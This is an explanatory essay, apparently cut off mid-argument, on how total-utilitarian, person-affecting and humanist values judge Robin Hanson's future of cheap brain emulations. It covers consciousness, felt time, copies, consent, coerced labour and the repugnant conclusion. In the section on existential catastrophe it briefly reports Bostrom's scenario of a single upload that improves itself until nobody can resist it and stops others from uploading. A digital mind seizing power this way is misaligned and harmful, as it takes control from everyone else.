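# How total-utilitarian, person-affecting and humanist values judge a future of emulated minds

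## The emulation scenario and the questions it puts to ethics

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has yet built one of a human being, but economists and philosophers have studied what would follow if emulations became cheap. An emulation of a good lawyer could do a good lawyer's work, and software costs little to copy, so emulations might come to do nearly all the work and make up nearly all of the population. A society in which that has happened is called an em world.

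Writers who accept the same description of such a society have variously called it a great gain, a tolerable change, and the worst thing that could happen. They disagree mostly about what is valuable. An em world might hold a thousand times as many minds as the world does now, most of them poor and hard at work, while the people alive at the start could end up rich, dead, or running as software themselves. Whether this is good depends on how much weight one gives to the number of lives, to the people who already exist, and to the human species. Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, and different numbers of people, exist, offers most of the tools for thinking about this question.

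### How one would make an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of emulating a brain into recording, mapping and modelling. Researchers record how neurons fire while the brain is alive. After death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, photograph each section under a microscope and trace every neuron from one section to the next. They then build a computer model that has the same wiring and reproduces the recorded activity. The mapping destroys the brain, so anyone who becomes an emulation this way stops living as a biological person.

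None of this requires a theory of how thought works. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he compared making an upload, his word then for an emulation, to moving a program to a new machine. A programmer can do that without understanding the program, provided she understands the language it is written in. For a brain, the language is the behaviour of small units such as cells and synapses, together with the connections between them.

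A model can also match a person's behaviour without working the way that person's brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues call such a model a simulation, and reserve "emulation" for a model that produces the behaviour through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would either contain a trace of the memory or report that there was none. Much of the ethical argument assumes that scanning carries something of the person over into the machine, and the diary model gives no reason to assume this. The definition does not settle whether consciousness carries over too.

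Work on animals has moved quickly but is still a long way from human beings. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, presented the largest complete wiring map so far, covering more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections from a male fruit fly, and wrote that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain remains out of reach. The largest piece of human brain imaged in comparable detail measures about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Recording neural activity lags behind mapping, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which researchers had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons at once, cell by cell. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) concedes that the company's widely watched simulated fly is "very much a work-in-progress". The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome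 models* reported that, two weeks after the company announced it had "uploaded" a fly brain, a University of Washington team got a network based on a worm's wiring to drive a digital fly's body. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured the brain behind it. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put full emulations of the fruit fly and the zebrafish three to eight years away, and a human one "a few decades".

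### Hanson's em world

Hanson gives the most detailed account of what might come after, and it centres on copying. His 1994 essay imagines an emulated contract lawyer to whom somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. Hanson suggests that she might well agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, by which he means "better to have existed than not". The copy needs no childhood or law school, so it can start work at once, and a lender can advance the price of its hardware and be repaid from its wages. As long as contract lawyers earn more than the lowest wage at which she would think a copy's life worth living, she has no reason to refuse another copy, and each copy lowers the wage a little. Unless somebody stops them, a few emulations who reason this way are enough to bring the wage in their trade down to about the lowest that any one of them will accept, and colleagues who hold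 out for more lose their work.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes a society built on this mechanism. Once employers can choose among emulations of about a thousand people, and have found about a thousand useful ways to adjust them, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and utilities an emulation needs. Hanson points out that most people before the industrial era lived on comparable terms. Most of the wages go to copies of the thousand most productive originals, people about as exceptional as heads of state or Olympic gold medallists. These copies work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it. They are poor in that they can afford little beyond their own running costs, but they live mostly in comfortable virtual reality and need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness.

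Most of them are also temporary. At the start of the working day, a worker splits off a copy, which Hanson calls a spur. The spur does its task, often in about an hour of its own time, and has stopped or retired by the end of the day. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a spur as experience they choose not to remember rather than as a death. This does not settle whether each spur has a life of its own that should be counted.

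In the scenario, a typical emulation thinks a thousand times faster than a human, so it experiences a thousand years in one calendar year. The economy doubles every few weeks, and the whole era lasts a calendar year or two before some further change ends it.

Biological people can no longer earn wages in this scenario, and live on their investments much as pensioners do now. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks while their total wealth grows fast. Hanson thinks that emulations might leave them in peace for the same reasons that workers today rarely kill or rob the retired. But he also considers the fate of humans harder to predict than that of emulations, because so little in the em economy depends on humans. He advises anyone hoping to survive the transition to hold assets other than the ability to work. A person with no such assets would therefore depend on somebody's generosity or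 on public policy, and a figure for average human wealth would not show this distribution problem.

This scenario is the work of one forecaster, Hanson, who assumes that emulations are cheap and applies standard results from economics and other sciences. He settles open details by choosing whichever value seems most likely or simplest to analyse. He usually assumes competitive markets and light regulation. A world authority able to restrict copying could keep wages up, but he doubts that it could easily monitor everyone closely enough. He also assumes that other forms of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. The Allen Institute's estimate of a few decades leaves plenty of time for that assumption to fail. The ethical question of how good such a world would be if it came about remains even if the forecast is wrong. Hanson's own answer is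 favourable on the whole, but a reader can accept every step of his forecast and still reject that answer.

### Welfare and three ways of valuing a future

Welfare is how good a life is for the one who lives it. Theories differ on whether this depends on how the life feels from the inside or on how it actually goes, but it does not include the life's usefulness to others. The neutral level is zero welfare, the point at which a life is neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

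Hanson's lawyer goes on accepting copies until she estimates that another copy's life would not be worth living. Competition therefore pushes living standards down towards the neutral level, as judged by the most willing workers. Hanson expects selection to favour uploads who value life even when it is hard or short. Such minds may overrate their lives, or they may enjoy lives that others would find grim, and an observer cannot tell which from the wage alone.

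Total utilitarianism holds that a world is better the greater its sum of welfare, whoever has it. If person *i* has welfare *wᵢ*, the value of a world is *w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ*, where *n* is the number of people who ever live in it. A new life above the neutral level adds as much to the sum as an equal gain to someone already alive.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for particular people. Adding happy people is therefore not in itself an improvement, because someone who never exists misses nothing. When applied to emulations, the view gives special weight to existing people, meaning those alive when the choice is made.

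Two kinds of humanist values give weight to something beyond any sum of welfare. Species humanism values the human species itself, so the disappearance of biological humans would be a loss even if they all lived full and happy lives. Humanism about goods values things typical of human life, such as friendship, art, play, love and raising children, wherever they occur. A future with emulations could satisfy one kind without the other. Emulations with rich friendships and a living art would preserve much of what humanism about goods values, even after the last biological person had died. A population of bored biological pensioners would keep the species going but lose most of those goods. Hanson thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any large human capacity entirely, but that competition might weaken their inclination towards art, sex or parenting, and he expects emulated children to be rare.

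### When does a future count as a catastrophe?

Much writing about the long-term future tries to settle such matters with the term "existential catastrophe", meaning an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

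Emulations of human minds are intelligent and come from Earth. If they also count as alive, an em world with no biological people does not meet Bostrom's condition of annihilation, and the extinction of *Homo sapiens* is not by itself an existential catastrophe. A species humanist will think the definition wrongly excludes that extinction. Even the annihilation of all intelligent life is a disaster only if being alive is not worse than not existing, which Bostrom acknowledges his category of sudden extinction assumes.

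Potential has to be potential for something, and an em world might realise a great deal of one thing and very little of another. In his classification of disasters, Bostrom calls an outcome a "shriek" if humanity's successors reach a very advanced state but realise only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In one of his examples, a single upload improves itself until nobody can resist it, stops everyone else from uploading and shapes the world to suit its own preferences. He expects that this would be bad according to most reasonable values. For less extreme cases, he admits that "unless we know what is 'desirable', we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks".

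Bostrom then shows how much the classification depends on what counts as a desirable future. If such a future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, even a perfectly smooth transition to an advanced civilisation eighty years from now would be an existential disaster. Almost all of today's people would have died before it happened, unless medicine or the freezing of bodies had preserved them. Without that requirement, the same eighty years would only be a delay. He calls the underlying problem profound and leaves it unresolved.

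Hanson's economy raises the same difficulty under another of Bostrom's headings, the whimper, in which a civilisation evolves gradually until the things we value disappear or survive only in tiny amounts. Competition that selects tireless workers from a thousand originals could fit this description, or it could be an ordinary change of habits, depending on what counts among "the things we value". Stopping the technology raises the same question, because a permanent halt to progress falls under a third heading, the crunch. On some values, a successful ban on emulation would therefore be the catastrophe.

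Later definitions of existential catastrophe still depend on a choice of values. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, wrote that it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to, and asked among other things whether to define it by a loss of potential or by a loss of expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Calculating expected value requires a scale of value. Both definitions also require a benchmark against which to judge a future better or worse. An em world could be much better than the present and still have only a small fraction of the value of the best attainable future. Calling it an existential catastrophe therefore already assumes a set of values and a benchmark, so the label is not an independent reason to reject it.

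### Four test worlds

The table describes four worlds. Judging the same worlds by each set of values helps show which facts affect each judgment. Welfare is the amount each individual will have from the moment of choice onward.

| World | The 8 billion existing people | New emulations | Biological species |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-emulation world | Live on, with 50 units each | None | Continues |
| Retirement world | Live on as rich retirees, with 60 units each | 8 trillion, with 2 units each | Continues |
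| Replacement world | Die early and get nothing more | 8 trillion, with 2 units each | Ends |
| Mass-scanning world | All undergo destructive scanning; their emulations have 60 units each | 8 trillion, with 2 units each | Ends |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the welfare of an emulation. The figure of 2 units is based on the assumptions that emulations have welfare and that a life near subsistence, often a short one, falls slightly above the neutral level. The figure of 60 units for every existing person in the retirement world is based on the assumption that the new wealth reaches people who own no investments. For simplicity, the count omits biological people born later, even where the species continues.

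Each world raises one main question. In the retirement world, it is whether the number of lives matters. This world has 8 trillion new lives that each add a little welfare, and each existing person gains 10 units. Anyone who prefers it to the no-emulation world must say whether the new lives are part of the reason or whether the gain to existing people is the whole reason.

The replacement world raises the question of the fate of existing people. Its new emulations are as numerous and well off as those in the retirement world, but the 8 billion existing people have died and lost everything they had to look forward to. The human species has also ended, so someone who objects to this world may object to the deaths, the extinction or both.

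The mass-scanning world helps distinguish these objections because it also ends the species but leaves 8 billion minds with 60 units each. How it compares with the other worlds depends on whether a person survives destructive scanning. If she does, existing people fare exactly as they do in the retirement world, and the only remaining difference is the end of the biological species, which matters to a species humanist. If she does not, all 8 billion people have died, as in the replacement world, and the 60 units belong to newcomers who remember their lives.

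## Which emulated lives count, and for how much

Three of the four test worlds contain 8 trillion new emulations with 2 units of welfare each, or 16 trillion units in all. That total assumes that emulations feel something, that their time counts at the rate they experience it, that every copy is a full additional life, and that these lives are slightly good rather than slightly bad. Philosophers and economists dispute all four assumptions. Defenders of total utilitarian, person-affecting and humanist values all face these disputes, because they need to know what, if anything, is experienced in the machines, and by whom, before they can judge these worlds.

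### Consciousness

The usual case for conscious emulations assumes that a mind depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, accept this and infer that sufficiently accurate emulations of human brains would be conscious. In support, they cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines surgeons replacing a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that pass on exactly the same signals. The patient behaves normally throughout and still reports colours and pains. If her experience gradually faded, she would be badly wrong about her own mind although nothing in her reasoning had changed. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. Chalmers finds it more plausible that her experience stays the same throughout.

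Bostrom and Shulman reject John Searle's view that simulating a brain no more produces thought than simulating a storm makes anything wet. They also reject integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical pattern of causes inside a system and so implies that a machine could do everything a brain does and feel almost nothing. Chalmers's surgery is weaker against this theory than against Searle, because a brain of chips keeps the original pattern of physical connections, whereas an emulation on an ordinary processor reproduces it only in software. The physicist Adrian Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, doubts that anyone can settle the matter yet, since there are no firm facts about consciousness to test the theories against.

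Asking emulations whether they have feelings would not help, because an accurate emulation would say yes either way. As Hanson points out, an emulation must act as if it feels because it acts like the original person, and many people will believe it has feelings for that reason.

If *p* is the probability that emulations have welfare at all, their expected total is *p* × 16 trillion units, which is 8 trillion at *p* = 0.5 and 1.6 trillion at *p* = 0.1. But if the emulations all run on similar hardware, probably either nearly all of them feel something or nearly none do. At *p* = 0.5, the actual total would then be equally likely to be near 16 trillion units or near zero, rather than close to the expected 8 trillion.

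Multiplying by *p* also assumes that a being without consciousness has no welfare. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* (2024) that this may be wrong. If getting what it wants is good for a being, and any being that can benefit in this way has welfare, then there are good reasons to think that some beings without consciousness have welfare. An unfeeling emulation that wanted to finish a proof, and did, might have a life of some value. Someone who thinks that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter will reject the first condition and keep multiplying by *p*.

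The successors of the first faithful emulations may be less likely to be conscious. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes his worry that competition might eventually favour minds without consciousness if consciousness does not help them compete economically, and that Earth could then have a flourishing economy that benefits no one.

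### Speed

Suppose an emulation runs at Hanson's typical speed, a thousand times human speed, and builds up its 2 units of welfare evenly over one calendar year. It experiences a thousand years in that time, each worth 0.002 units. If welfare depends on calendar time instead of experienced time, the emulation has had only one year of mild contentment, worth 0.002 units, and the 8 trillion emulations together have 16 billion units rather than 16 trillion. That is less than the 80 billion units that existing people gain in the retirement world by becoming rich.

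Most writers on digital minds measure emulated lives in subjective time, meaning time as the mind experiences it. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. If the operators of a simulated town doubled the speed of its hardware overnight, the residents would have the same conversations and the same headaches, and nothing they could notice would change. It seems odd to say that their lives would lose half their value because they took half as long by the clock.

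In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen argues that this confidence is premature, because nobody has explained what felt duration is in a way that shows why it would matter. Mere beliefs about time do not matter, since a person who has six minutes of pain and believes it was five is no better off. On one theory, events seem slow when a person's thoughts outpace them, as drivers report after a crash. Mogensen accepts that this may explain the feeling, but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the person thinks faster while it lasts.

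Another theory divides experience into frames, like a film, and holds that an event feels longer when it contains more frames. Mogensen can think of only one reason the number of frames would matter. If pain comes in bursts with gaps between them, more frames might mean that the pain fills more of each second. But then the pain is worse because it takes up more clock time, which doesn't support the view that felt time matters in itself.

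*Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* addresses the simulated town. It suggests that two experiences are indistinguishable if their instants can be paired off so that nobody could tell the members of any pair apart. A steady pain lasting one second is indistinguishable in this sense from an identical pain lasting two seconds, since each instant of the first pairs with the instant at twice its time in the second. Yet two seconds of pain are surely worse than one. So the residents' inability to tell the difference does not prove that their welfare is the same.

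One reader of that post raised a good objection. A processor with a slower clock carries its signals just as fast but waits longer between steps, and a longer wait may add no more experience than a longer spell of unconsciousness would. If so, slowing an emulation lengthens the gaps without changing the amount of experience, as defenders of subjective time claim. This assumes that experience happens during the steps, which no theory of consciousness has yet established. Still, Mogensen's example of a continuous pain fits a brain better than a digital computer.

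Mogensen is not certain of his own view. He gives a probability of 10 to 30 per cent that animals differ in their rate of experience in ways that matter morally, and says that this range is not very stable. He would also put significantly less weight on the welfare of fast digital minds. Applying a probability of 20 per cent to emulations, and weighting the two ways of measuring time accordingly, gives an expected total of about 3.2 trillion units. A fairly sceptical reader would therefore divide the original total by about five, while a reader certain that calendar time is the right measure would divide it by a thousand.

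### Copies

A population of 8 trillion that descends from about a thousand people will contain many near-duplicates. Kent asks whether a repeated life is worth as much as a new one. He imagines Alice, who is 21 and terminally ill, with just enough time left for a brain scan. Programmers can then run the rest of her life on a computer, in a simulated world rich enough to give her a good life. Nobody outside observes the simulation, and it affects nothing outside. The program is deterministic, so every run repeats the same life, including every thought. The programmers can run Alice's life *N* times, or they can scan *N* dying people and run each life once.

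If each life has value *V*, *N* runs of Alice and *N* different lives are both worth *NV*. One scan is likely to cost less than *N* scans, so someone who adds up the value of lives should prefer the *N* runs of Alice. Kent offers two intuitions against this. The stronger, which he calls replication futility, is that running Alice's life again adds nothing, because her life is already part of the history of the universe. The weaker, replication inferiority, is that *N* runs of Alice are worth less than *N* different lives, though perhaps more than one. He finds no reason to care whether the runs happen at the same time or one after another.

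Some theories of mind support replication futility directly. If an experience is just a pattern of information processing, then two machines running the same pattern may produce only one experience between them. It is also unclear how to count machines. If every wire in a computer were split lengthwise, the result could be described as two computers running in parallel, but nobody would think this had doubled the number of minds.

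The support for replication inferiority rests more on intuition. An eleventh orange is worth less than the first because the eater has had enough, but nobody in the experiment can tire of repeated Alices, and Alice herself has no memory of the other runs. Kent still finds it hard to escape the thought that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. He also raises fairness, since giving Alice *N* lives leaves none for the others who could have had one each.

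Kent then makes the copies slightly different, so that in one run a spot in Alice's visual field is briefly the wrong shade. Such a small change can hardly turn a worthless repetition into a life of full value, so any discount for identical lives must apply almost in full to nearly identical ones. The discount then requires some measure of how different two lives are, which Kent does not claim to have. He also warns against applying such a measure to people now alive, because it could easily become an excuse for treating some disfavoured group as interchangeable.

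Bostrom and Shulman take the opposite view, that two runs of one program produce "twice as much" experience as a single run. The strongest argument for their view comes from bad lives. Kent stipulates that Alice's life is good, but if it were agony, replication futility would imply that a torturer who had run the program once could run it a million more times without making anything worse. Few people would accept that, and anyone who rejects it but still thinks repeated happiness adds nothing needs to explain the difference.

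The choice greatly changes the total. A million near-identical lives of 2 units each come to 2 million units by simple addition, but only about 2 units if replication futility holds. Replication inferiority allows almost any total in between. For example, if the second copy counted for half a life, the third for a third, and so on, the total would be about 29 units.

But most working emulations would not stay nearly identical for long. Hanson expects copies made at different times to vary widely in how closely they resemble each other, and he thinks a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be different. Two copies of a lawyer who have spent ten years with different clients and friends are perhaps as alike as identical twins, and nobody counts a twin's life for less. Kent's argument is strongest for copies that start from the same state, do the same short task and stop.

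### Copies that last an hour

Hanson's spurs are copies of this kind. He once compared losing one to being too drunk to remember a party, since only the experience since the last split disappears. He also expects selection to favour emulations who see it that way, because those who dread deletion will turn down profitable work. That would explain why emulations came to hold this belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true. Bostrom, by contrast, describes switching off a copy as, in a sense, killing a person.

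How much a copy loses when it is stopped probably depends on how long it has been running. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory and character. On a view like his, a copy stopped after an hour loses little, about as much as a person who forgets an evening, because somebody who shares all of its memories except the last hour carries on. After ten years of separate experience, the copy would lose much more than that.

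If a worker splits off ten spurs for an hour each, the total welfare is the same whether one describes them as ten very short lives or as ten extra hours in a single life. An hour of pleasant work counts the same whether or not anybody remembers it. The description does matter when one compares a spur's life with an alternative. A spur that has a pleasant hour is no worse off than if it had never existed. But if it could have gone on running for years, deletion deprives it of those years and frustrates any wish it has to continue.

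### Would the lives be worth living?

Hanson infers the value of emulated lives from the choices of the people who lead them. An emulation who is asked to allow a copy shares the copy's past, so she is well placed to judge what comes next, and she can refuse if she expects the copy to regret existing. So he doesn't see the copies' greater poverty as an objection. He compares emulations who choose many poorer copies over one richer one to parents who give up a life of leisure to have children. *The Age of Em* adds that automation would leave mostly jobs with some mental challenge, that workers could look forward to a comfortable retirement, and that poverty would hurt less where nearly everybody is poor.

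The first step of the inference is weak, because the person who agrees to be copied does not have to live the copy's life. In Hanson's example, the original keeps her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy begins with none of them. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* noted that an egoist who does not identify with her copies might agree to copying with almost no assurance about what happens to them.

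Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who debated the scenario with Hanson, objects that selection can produce unhappy minds that still want to live. Suppose two equally able programmers offer themselves for copying. One would have a life worth 2 units but insists on a slightly higher wage. The other would have a miserable life, worth minus 2, but fears not existing so much that she will accept any terms. Employers copy the second programmer, and Hanson's test counts the lives in the resulting vast workforce as worth living because the copies sincerely report that they would rather exist than not.

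Bostrom and Shulman also think that an emulation should consent before it is put to work, but that consent is not always enough to protect it. They advise against creating minds that will probably be unhappy, even if those minds would endorse having been created, and they warn that one unusually compliant individual could multiply into a vast exploited underclass.

Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed committed to thinking that the typical animal, and the typical human in history, had a life not worth living. This implication makes Armstrong's objection harder to accept but doesn't refute it, because evolution would have given animals a drive to survive whether or not they enjoyed their lives. Hanson also asks critics to study the em world from the point of view of its typical residents, including what they enjoy and take pride in, before rejecting it. That is reasonable advice, though it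 relies heavily on the testimony that Armstrong distrusts.

Much depends on whether happy people work better. If they do, competition for productive workers will tend to select for happiness as well as persistence, and Armstrong's miserable programmer will lose her place to a cheerful one. Bostrom treats this as an open question. Emulations would be free of injury and sickness, which is a reason to expect them to be happy, but a trait that was useful to our ancestors may not stay useful in a new economy.

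### Pain as a motivator

So far the emulations have been free to refuse. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan asks why their creators would not motivate them by threatening hunger, exhaustion, pain or sudden death, and carry out the threats often enough to be credible. Hanson's book argues that employers today hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it works poorly in advanced jobs. Caplan answers that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Where workers could not quit, as in the forced labour of Stalin's Russia and Nazi Germany, their masters used pain freely. Even Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed to produce a bomb.

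Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had not ruled out enslaved emulations, but saw no good reason to expect most emulations to be slaves. He argued that most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was fierce, and that slaves have not been known for outstanding productivity. Threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour. He thinks the best guide to emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and nobody uses torture to motivate them.

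This reply does not easily explain Caplan's nuclear scientists, whose work was neither routine nor physical, although one successful project under threat does not show that the threat made them better at physics. Caplan also weakens his own case elsewhere in the review by predicting that employers would mostly copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Owners would have little reason to use pain on such workers. Hanson therefore has the stronger argument about the typical emulation.

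The welfare total, however, depends on more than the typical emulation. When most lives are only slightly above the neutral level, a small minority of terrible ones can cancel them out. Suppose a tortured emulation's life is worth minus 50 units, as bad as an existing person's remaining life in the no-emulation world is good. If one emulation in 26 has such a life and the other 25 have 2 units each, the total is zero.

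Hanson's earlier writing gives some reason to take such a minority seriously. In 1994 he warned that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload could make millions more and torture them into slave labour, and he noted that torturing an upload need leave no physical evidence. He also considered whether investors might use torture to reshape an upload's values, retrying from the same starting point until it worked. He suspected that human values vary enough to make this unnecessary, but thought that if it were effective, someone would probably do it.

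### What can turn the total negative

The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the resulting total for the new emulations.

| Assumption changed | Total welfare of the new emulations |
|---|---|
| None | 16 trillion units |
| Emulations have a 10 per cent chance of having welfare | 1.6 trillion units (expected) |
| Welfare goes by calendar time, at 1,000 times human speed | 16 billion units |
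| All the copies of each of 1,000 originals count as one life | 2,000 units |
| One emulation in 26 has a life at minus 50 units | 0 |
| The average life is 2 units below the neutral level | Minus 16 trillion units |

If every emulation is alike, the expected total is *p* × *n* × *t* × *w*, where *p* is the probability that emulations have welfare, *n* the number of lives after any discount for copies, *t* the length of each life and *w* its average welfare per unit of time. The first three can bring the total close to zero, but they cannot be negative, so only *w* determines whether the total is good or bad. Doubts about consciousness therefore move the expected total closer to zero, whether the emulations would be happy or miserable.

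In a mixed population, the other inputs can also change the sign of the total, because they affect how much each emulation counts. Suppose that for every contented emulation running at human speed, with 0.02 units a year, there is a weary one running a thousand times faster, with minus 0.002 units for each year it experiences. The pair's total is 0.018 units a year if counted by calendar time, but minus 1.98 if counted by subjective time, because the weary emulation experiences a thousand years in each calendar year.

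Copies have a similar effect for anyone who thinks that repeated happiness adds nothing while repeated suffering always makes things worse. If a million near-identical emulations have 2 units each, and pirates hold ten more copies at minus 50 each, simple addition gives a total of 1,999,500 units. If the happy copies count as one life and each tortured copy counts in full, the total is minus 498.

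## How total utilitarianism judges an emulation future

Total utilitarianism ranks the four test worlds by their sums of welfare. In the no-emulation world, 8 billion people with 50 units each have 400 billion units. In the retirement world, the same people have 480 billion and the emulations add 16,000 billion, totalling 16,480 billion. The replacement world has only the emulations' 16,000 billion. The mass-scanning world has 16,480 billion, the same as the retirement world.

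All three emulation worlds therefore have at least forty times as much welfare as the no-emulation world, and the differences among them are small. Because all 8 billion existing people die early in the replacement world, it has 480 billion fewer units of welfare than the retirement world, a difference of about 3 per cent. A total utilitarian thinks those deaths are bad, but 240 billion extra emulations with 2 units each would make up for them. If the land and energy that biological people use could support more extra emulations than that, a total utilitarian would judge the replacement world better.

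Whether a person survives destructive scanning also makes no difference to the total. Sixty units of welfare add the same amount whether they go to the woman who entered the scanner or to a newcomer who has her memories.

### How wrong the numbers could be

The replacement world matches the no-emulation world's total if its emulations have only 400 ÷ 8,000 = 0.05 units each, a fortieth of what they have in the example. The judgment therefore holds even if the example is far off about how pleasant emulated life would be, provided it is pleasant at all. It also holds under considerable doubt about whether emulations are conscious. If the chance that they have any welfare is only 10 per cent, the replacement world's expected total is still four times that of the no-emulation world. The no-emulation world has the higher expected total only if that chance is below 2.5 per cent.

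If welfare is instead counted by calendar time, the replacement world's total is divided by a thousand and falls far below the no-emulation world's.

Severe suffering among a small share of the population can do as much damage. If 1 per cent of the emulations in the replacement world have lives at minus 200 units, those 80 billion emulations have a combined minus 16,000 billion units. The other 7,920 billion have 15,840 billion, so the world's total is minus 160 billion, which is worse than the zero of an empty world. A visitor could interview dozens of emulations, find them all contented, and still not know whether the world was good or bad.

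### The present or the best attainable future

A total of 16,480 billion is far larger than the present 400 billion, but it can also be compared with the totals other futures could have reached. If the sum of welfare is what matters, a world that could have had far more welfare has lost something, even if nobody living there has cause to complain.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that such losses could be immense. With sufficiently advanced technology, the accessible part of the universe could support vast numbers of happy people, so every year of delay in settling it loses an immense number of possible lives. He concluded that utilitarians should still put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, because a delay loses only the years of the delay, whereas an existential catastrophe loses everything that would have come afterwards. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one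 per cent of a billion years is ten million years. He therefore estimated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste*, writers now usually use Bostrom's phrase to mean the value lost through failed or flawed expansion rather than through delay. An em world that spread through space could be a flawed expansion in this sense, because the minds filling its hardware might not be the ones that would benefit most from being there.

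Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give reasons to expect this. They call a being that derives more welfare than a human can from the same resources a "super-beneficiary", and they list nine ways digital minds might do this. Emulations have some of these advantages because they take few resources to copy and maintain, and they can run fast. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

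Other advantages require a different kind of mind. People enjoy food only when hungry, and boredom wears down most of their other pleasures. Evolution may also have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers who designed a mind from scratch could leave out boredom and make its pleasures as intense as our worst pains. They could also change its size. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient, and point out that much of the human cortex processes detailed vision, although blind people are no less aware than anyone else.

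If welfare consists in getting what one wants, designers could create a well-off mind by making its only wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers would not count such an odd preference toward welfare. Shulman and Bostrom reply that designers could give digital minds ordinary desires for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy them easily in virtual reality.

A faithful emulation inherits the original person's tendency to get bored as well as their talents, and employers in Hanson's scenario choose emulations for their productivity rather than their capacity for joy. Such a population is unlikely to come close to the most welfare its hardware could support. Suppose the same hardware could run 8 trillion engineered minds with 200 units each, as far above the neutral level as the tormented emulations were below it. The retirement world has about 1 per cent of the resulting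 total of 1,600,000 billion units, and the no-emulation world has 0.025 per cent.

A total utilitarian can therefore judge the same em world to be vastly better than the present and catastrophically worse than the best attainable future. Shulman and Bostrom write that many views that value creating good lives would count failing to create super-beneficiaries as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, though, a permanent ban on digital minds would be worse than a permanent em world.

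If the em economy were not permanent but gave way to something much better after a few years, very little would be lost, and Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two by the calendar. What came afterwards would then matter far more than the welfare of the emulations. *Superintelligence 18* quotes his suggestion that such an era might be far better able than ours to prevent the extinction of civilisation, and if he is right, this could be the best utilitarian argument for it. But if rushing into an em economy made the engineered world one percentage point less likely, the expected loss would be 16,000 billion units, almost as much as the 16,080 billion gained in moving from the no-emulation world to the retirement world.

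Engineered minds also revive an old objection to utilitarianism. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) dismisses the example, because in politics a trillionaire's loss counts for less than small gains to a hundred other people. That is a good reply as long as extra wealth benefits people less the more they have. But a digital mind can spend its wealth on running faster, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that, at least at lower speeds, doubling its hardware would nearly double the amount of life it experiences.

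Shulman and Bostrom's "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" accepts that, on a simple utilitarian view, once there were super-beneficiaries (minds that gain far more welfare from resources than humans do), we ought to give them all our resources and let humanity perish if it was no longer useful. Ordinary emulations would have to make way as well, because the argument for replacing people with emulations at 2 units of welfare also supports replacing those emulations with minds at 200.

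### The repugnant conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared two populations, now usually called A and Z. A has at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life. The people in Z have lives barely worth living, but there are so many of them that Z has more total welfare. Total utilitarians must say Z is better, however good the lives in A are. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion and spent years looking for a theory that would avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* traces the idea back to the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought population should grow until total happiness, not average happiness, reached its maximum.

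Anyone who thinks that welfare matters at all, when other things are equal, has to compare A with Z, so this problem is not only for utilitarians.

Hanson's economy comes close to producing Parfit's world Z, because copying multiplies lives while lowering living standards. The replacement world resembles Z, and the no-emulation world resembles A, though its population is slightly smaller than Parfit requires.

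Crooked Timber objects that Parfit's examples rely on intuitions about situations that could not exist in any actual polity. The objection is reasonable when the choice is between two imaginary planets, but it has less force against the em world. If the law permits copying and hardware is cheap, ordinary hiring decisions are enough to bring about Z without anyone planning it.

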